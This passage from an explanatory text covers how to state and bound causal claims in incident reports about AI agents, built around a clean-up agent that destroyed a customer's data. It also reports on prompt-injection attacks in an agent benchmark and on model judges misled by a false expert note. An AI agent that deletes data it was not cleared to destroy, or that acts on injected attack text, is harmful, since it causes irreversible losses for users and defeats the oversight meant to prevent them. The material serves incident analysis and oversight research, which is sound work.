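Words such as "probably" need a definition. In ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, "probably" means a likelihood above 66%, while the standard of proof in civil courts is more than 50%. A probability with a lower bound of 60% therefore meets the civil standard but not the ATSB's. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a coroner who examined a 2005 air crash in Queensland questioned using the 66% threshold for human behaviour, and also thought that minor issues should not need the same level of proof as major ones.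 A reviewer can reasonably use either threshold if the report states which.

Climate science offers a precedent for reporting such figures. Researchers compare the probability of an extreme event in the actual climate (p₁) with its probability in a world without human influence (p₀). *Climate Extreme Event Attribution and Multivariate Extreme Value Theory* (2021) defines the fraction of attributable risk as 1 − p₀/p₁ and links it to Pearl's theory. *Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2016) discusses what the theory implies for the wording of causal claims. The same formula gives the lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN), so the clean-up agent's fraction is 0.6. Without monotonicity, a reviewer should present this figure as a minimum for PN.

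### A proposed norm for explaining failures

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting norm for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history (the text of what it had seen and done). Anyone making such a claim should restore the agent's state, remove or change the part of the history they blame, and continue the run. They should repeat this many times unless they have shown that exact replay works. Alternatively, they can use a method of inferring causes that has been validated against real interventions, and report its accuracy. If they do neither, readers should treat the explanation as unverified.

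Under the norm, researchers would also provide a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely restored runs with an unedited history match the live run. For claims about frequencies, they would set the acceptable margin in advance.

Counting failures in transcripts is not enough, as an example from the same paper shows. In a collection of simulated attacks on agents, 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed attacks hidden in responses from online services, but the benchmark's designers had put the attack there in 84.6% of the tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio for service responses compared with local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that service responses were more dangerous.

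Wide adoption of this norm would be an improvement, but the norm doesn't cover bounds or noise models. The earlier re-runs of the clean-up agent would satisfy it if they came with a replay certificate, yet they only place PN between 0.80 and 0.91. A reviewer who reported a single value would be relying on a noise model that the norm doesn't require them to name. For incident claims, the norm should also require the harm rates with and without the change, the bounds on PN that those rates imply, and the noise model behind any single figure.

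### Whether bounds are too wide to be useful

A manager who asks whether requiring confirmation would have saved the data may not be satisfied with a probability "between 0.6 and 1". Reviewers have to reach a conclusion, and such a wide range can look evasive.

The range is often narrow enough for the decision. If the standard is "more probable than not", every value from 0.6 to 1 leads to the same verdict. If the customer lost $100,000 and the parties agree to settle in proportion to PN, they can negotiate between $60,000 and $100,000. If a reviewer assumed independent noise and reported only 0.96, that assumption would add $36,000 to the lowest figure, and the company couldn't tell from the report where the increase came from.

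The objection is stronger when the range includes the threshold, as it would if B's harm rate were 9%. The reviewer should then look for evidence that narrows the range, such as re-runs or details of the job. If there is none, somebody still has to decide whether to pay. A court would use the burden of proof, and a company might choose to give its customers the benefit of the doubt. Both are sensible ways to decide when the answer is unknown, but the report should not present the decision as a finding about what would have happened.

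### A finding for the clean-up agent

Suppose a draft report states, "Asking for confirmation would have prevented the loss." Using the logs and re-runs from the earlier examples, with a few details added, the company could replace that sentence with this:

> We asked whether the customer's data would still have existed at the end of the job if the delete tool had held each command for an engineer's approval, starting just before the fatal deletion. Requiring approval makes losses rarer in general. Among jobs that we assigned at random, the agent destroyed data in 490 of 4,900 without approval (10%; 95% interval 9.2% to 10.9%) and in 4 of 100 with it (4%; 1.1% to 9.9%). For this incident, we restored the agent and the server to the moment before the deletion. With the recorded random numbers, the agent issued the original command in 20 of 20 attempts. We then continued the run with fresh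 random numbers, and the agent destroyed the data in 45 of 50 unchanged runs and in 9 of 50 runs with approval. If those rates are exact, the probability that approval would have prevented this loss is between 0.80 and 0.91. Allowing for sampling error, it is between about 0.6 and 1, so we conclude that approval would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Readers who need one figure can use 0.80, which assumes that waiting for approval never destroys data that immediate deletion would have spared. We cannot verify that assumption. If the outcome with approval is instead independent of the outcome without it, the figure is 0.82. We do not know how the engineer on shift would have answered. A different engineer handled the requests in each re-run, without knowing about the loss, and our conclusion assumes that they were typical of the one on shift. We did not test approval from the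 start of the job.

The re-runs matter more here than the choice of noise model. With the general harm rates, the two noise models gave 0.6 and 0.96, but with the re-runs from the restored state they give nearly the same answer.

The finding doesn't quite justify "probably" in the ATSB's sense, because sampling error brings the lower limit down to 0.6. With four times as many re-runs and the same proportions, that limit would rise to about 0.7. But the re-runs need engineers who haven't heard about the loss, and the company might not have enough of them.

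### Reading someone else's report

Many reports rely on a language model's judgment of the log, and the accuracy of that judgment can be hard to assess. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge had no way to detect them, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags the matching clean runs. For faults that did not affect the outcome, the apparent detection rate was 45%, about 5 percentage points higher than the rate for clean runs.

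Judges can also defer to an earlier opinion, even when they can gather their own evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, but marked the run as failed because a false note from a supposed expert had called the move faulty. Readers should ask what the judge was told before it reviewed the run.

The following checklist applies to reports by people and by models.

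| Sign in the report | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| "Better safeguards", with no design or starting point | The claim is too vague to test |
| "Would have flagged" in the evidence but "would have prevented" in the summary | Nobody checked whether a person or program would have stopped the agent in time |
| General harm rates, followed by "so this loss would not have happened" | The reviewer has treated a rate claim as an incident claim |
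| A point estimate for one incident with no noise model | The reviewer has assumed one without saying so, often independence |
| Percentages without the number of runs | The difference may be due to chance |
| Re-runs with no unchanged control | A second attempt might have succeeded anyway |
| A restored snapshot with no comparison to the live run | The re-runs may have started from the wrong state |
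| An attacker or engineer who does exactly what the log shows, whatever the agent does | The reviewer has ignored their reactions |
| A monitor with a later version date than the incident | Its developers may have improved it using this very case |
| An AI judge's detection rate with no false-alarm rate | The judge may flag clean runs just as often |
| "They should have known", with no test on people unaware of the outcome | Hindsight may have made the warning look obvious |
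| "Not preventable", because nobody proved that it was | The reviewer has mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence |
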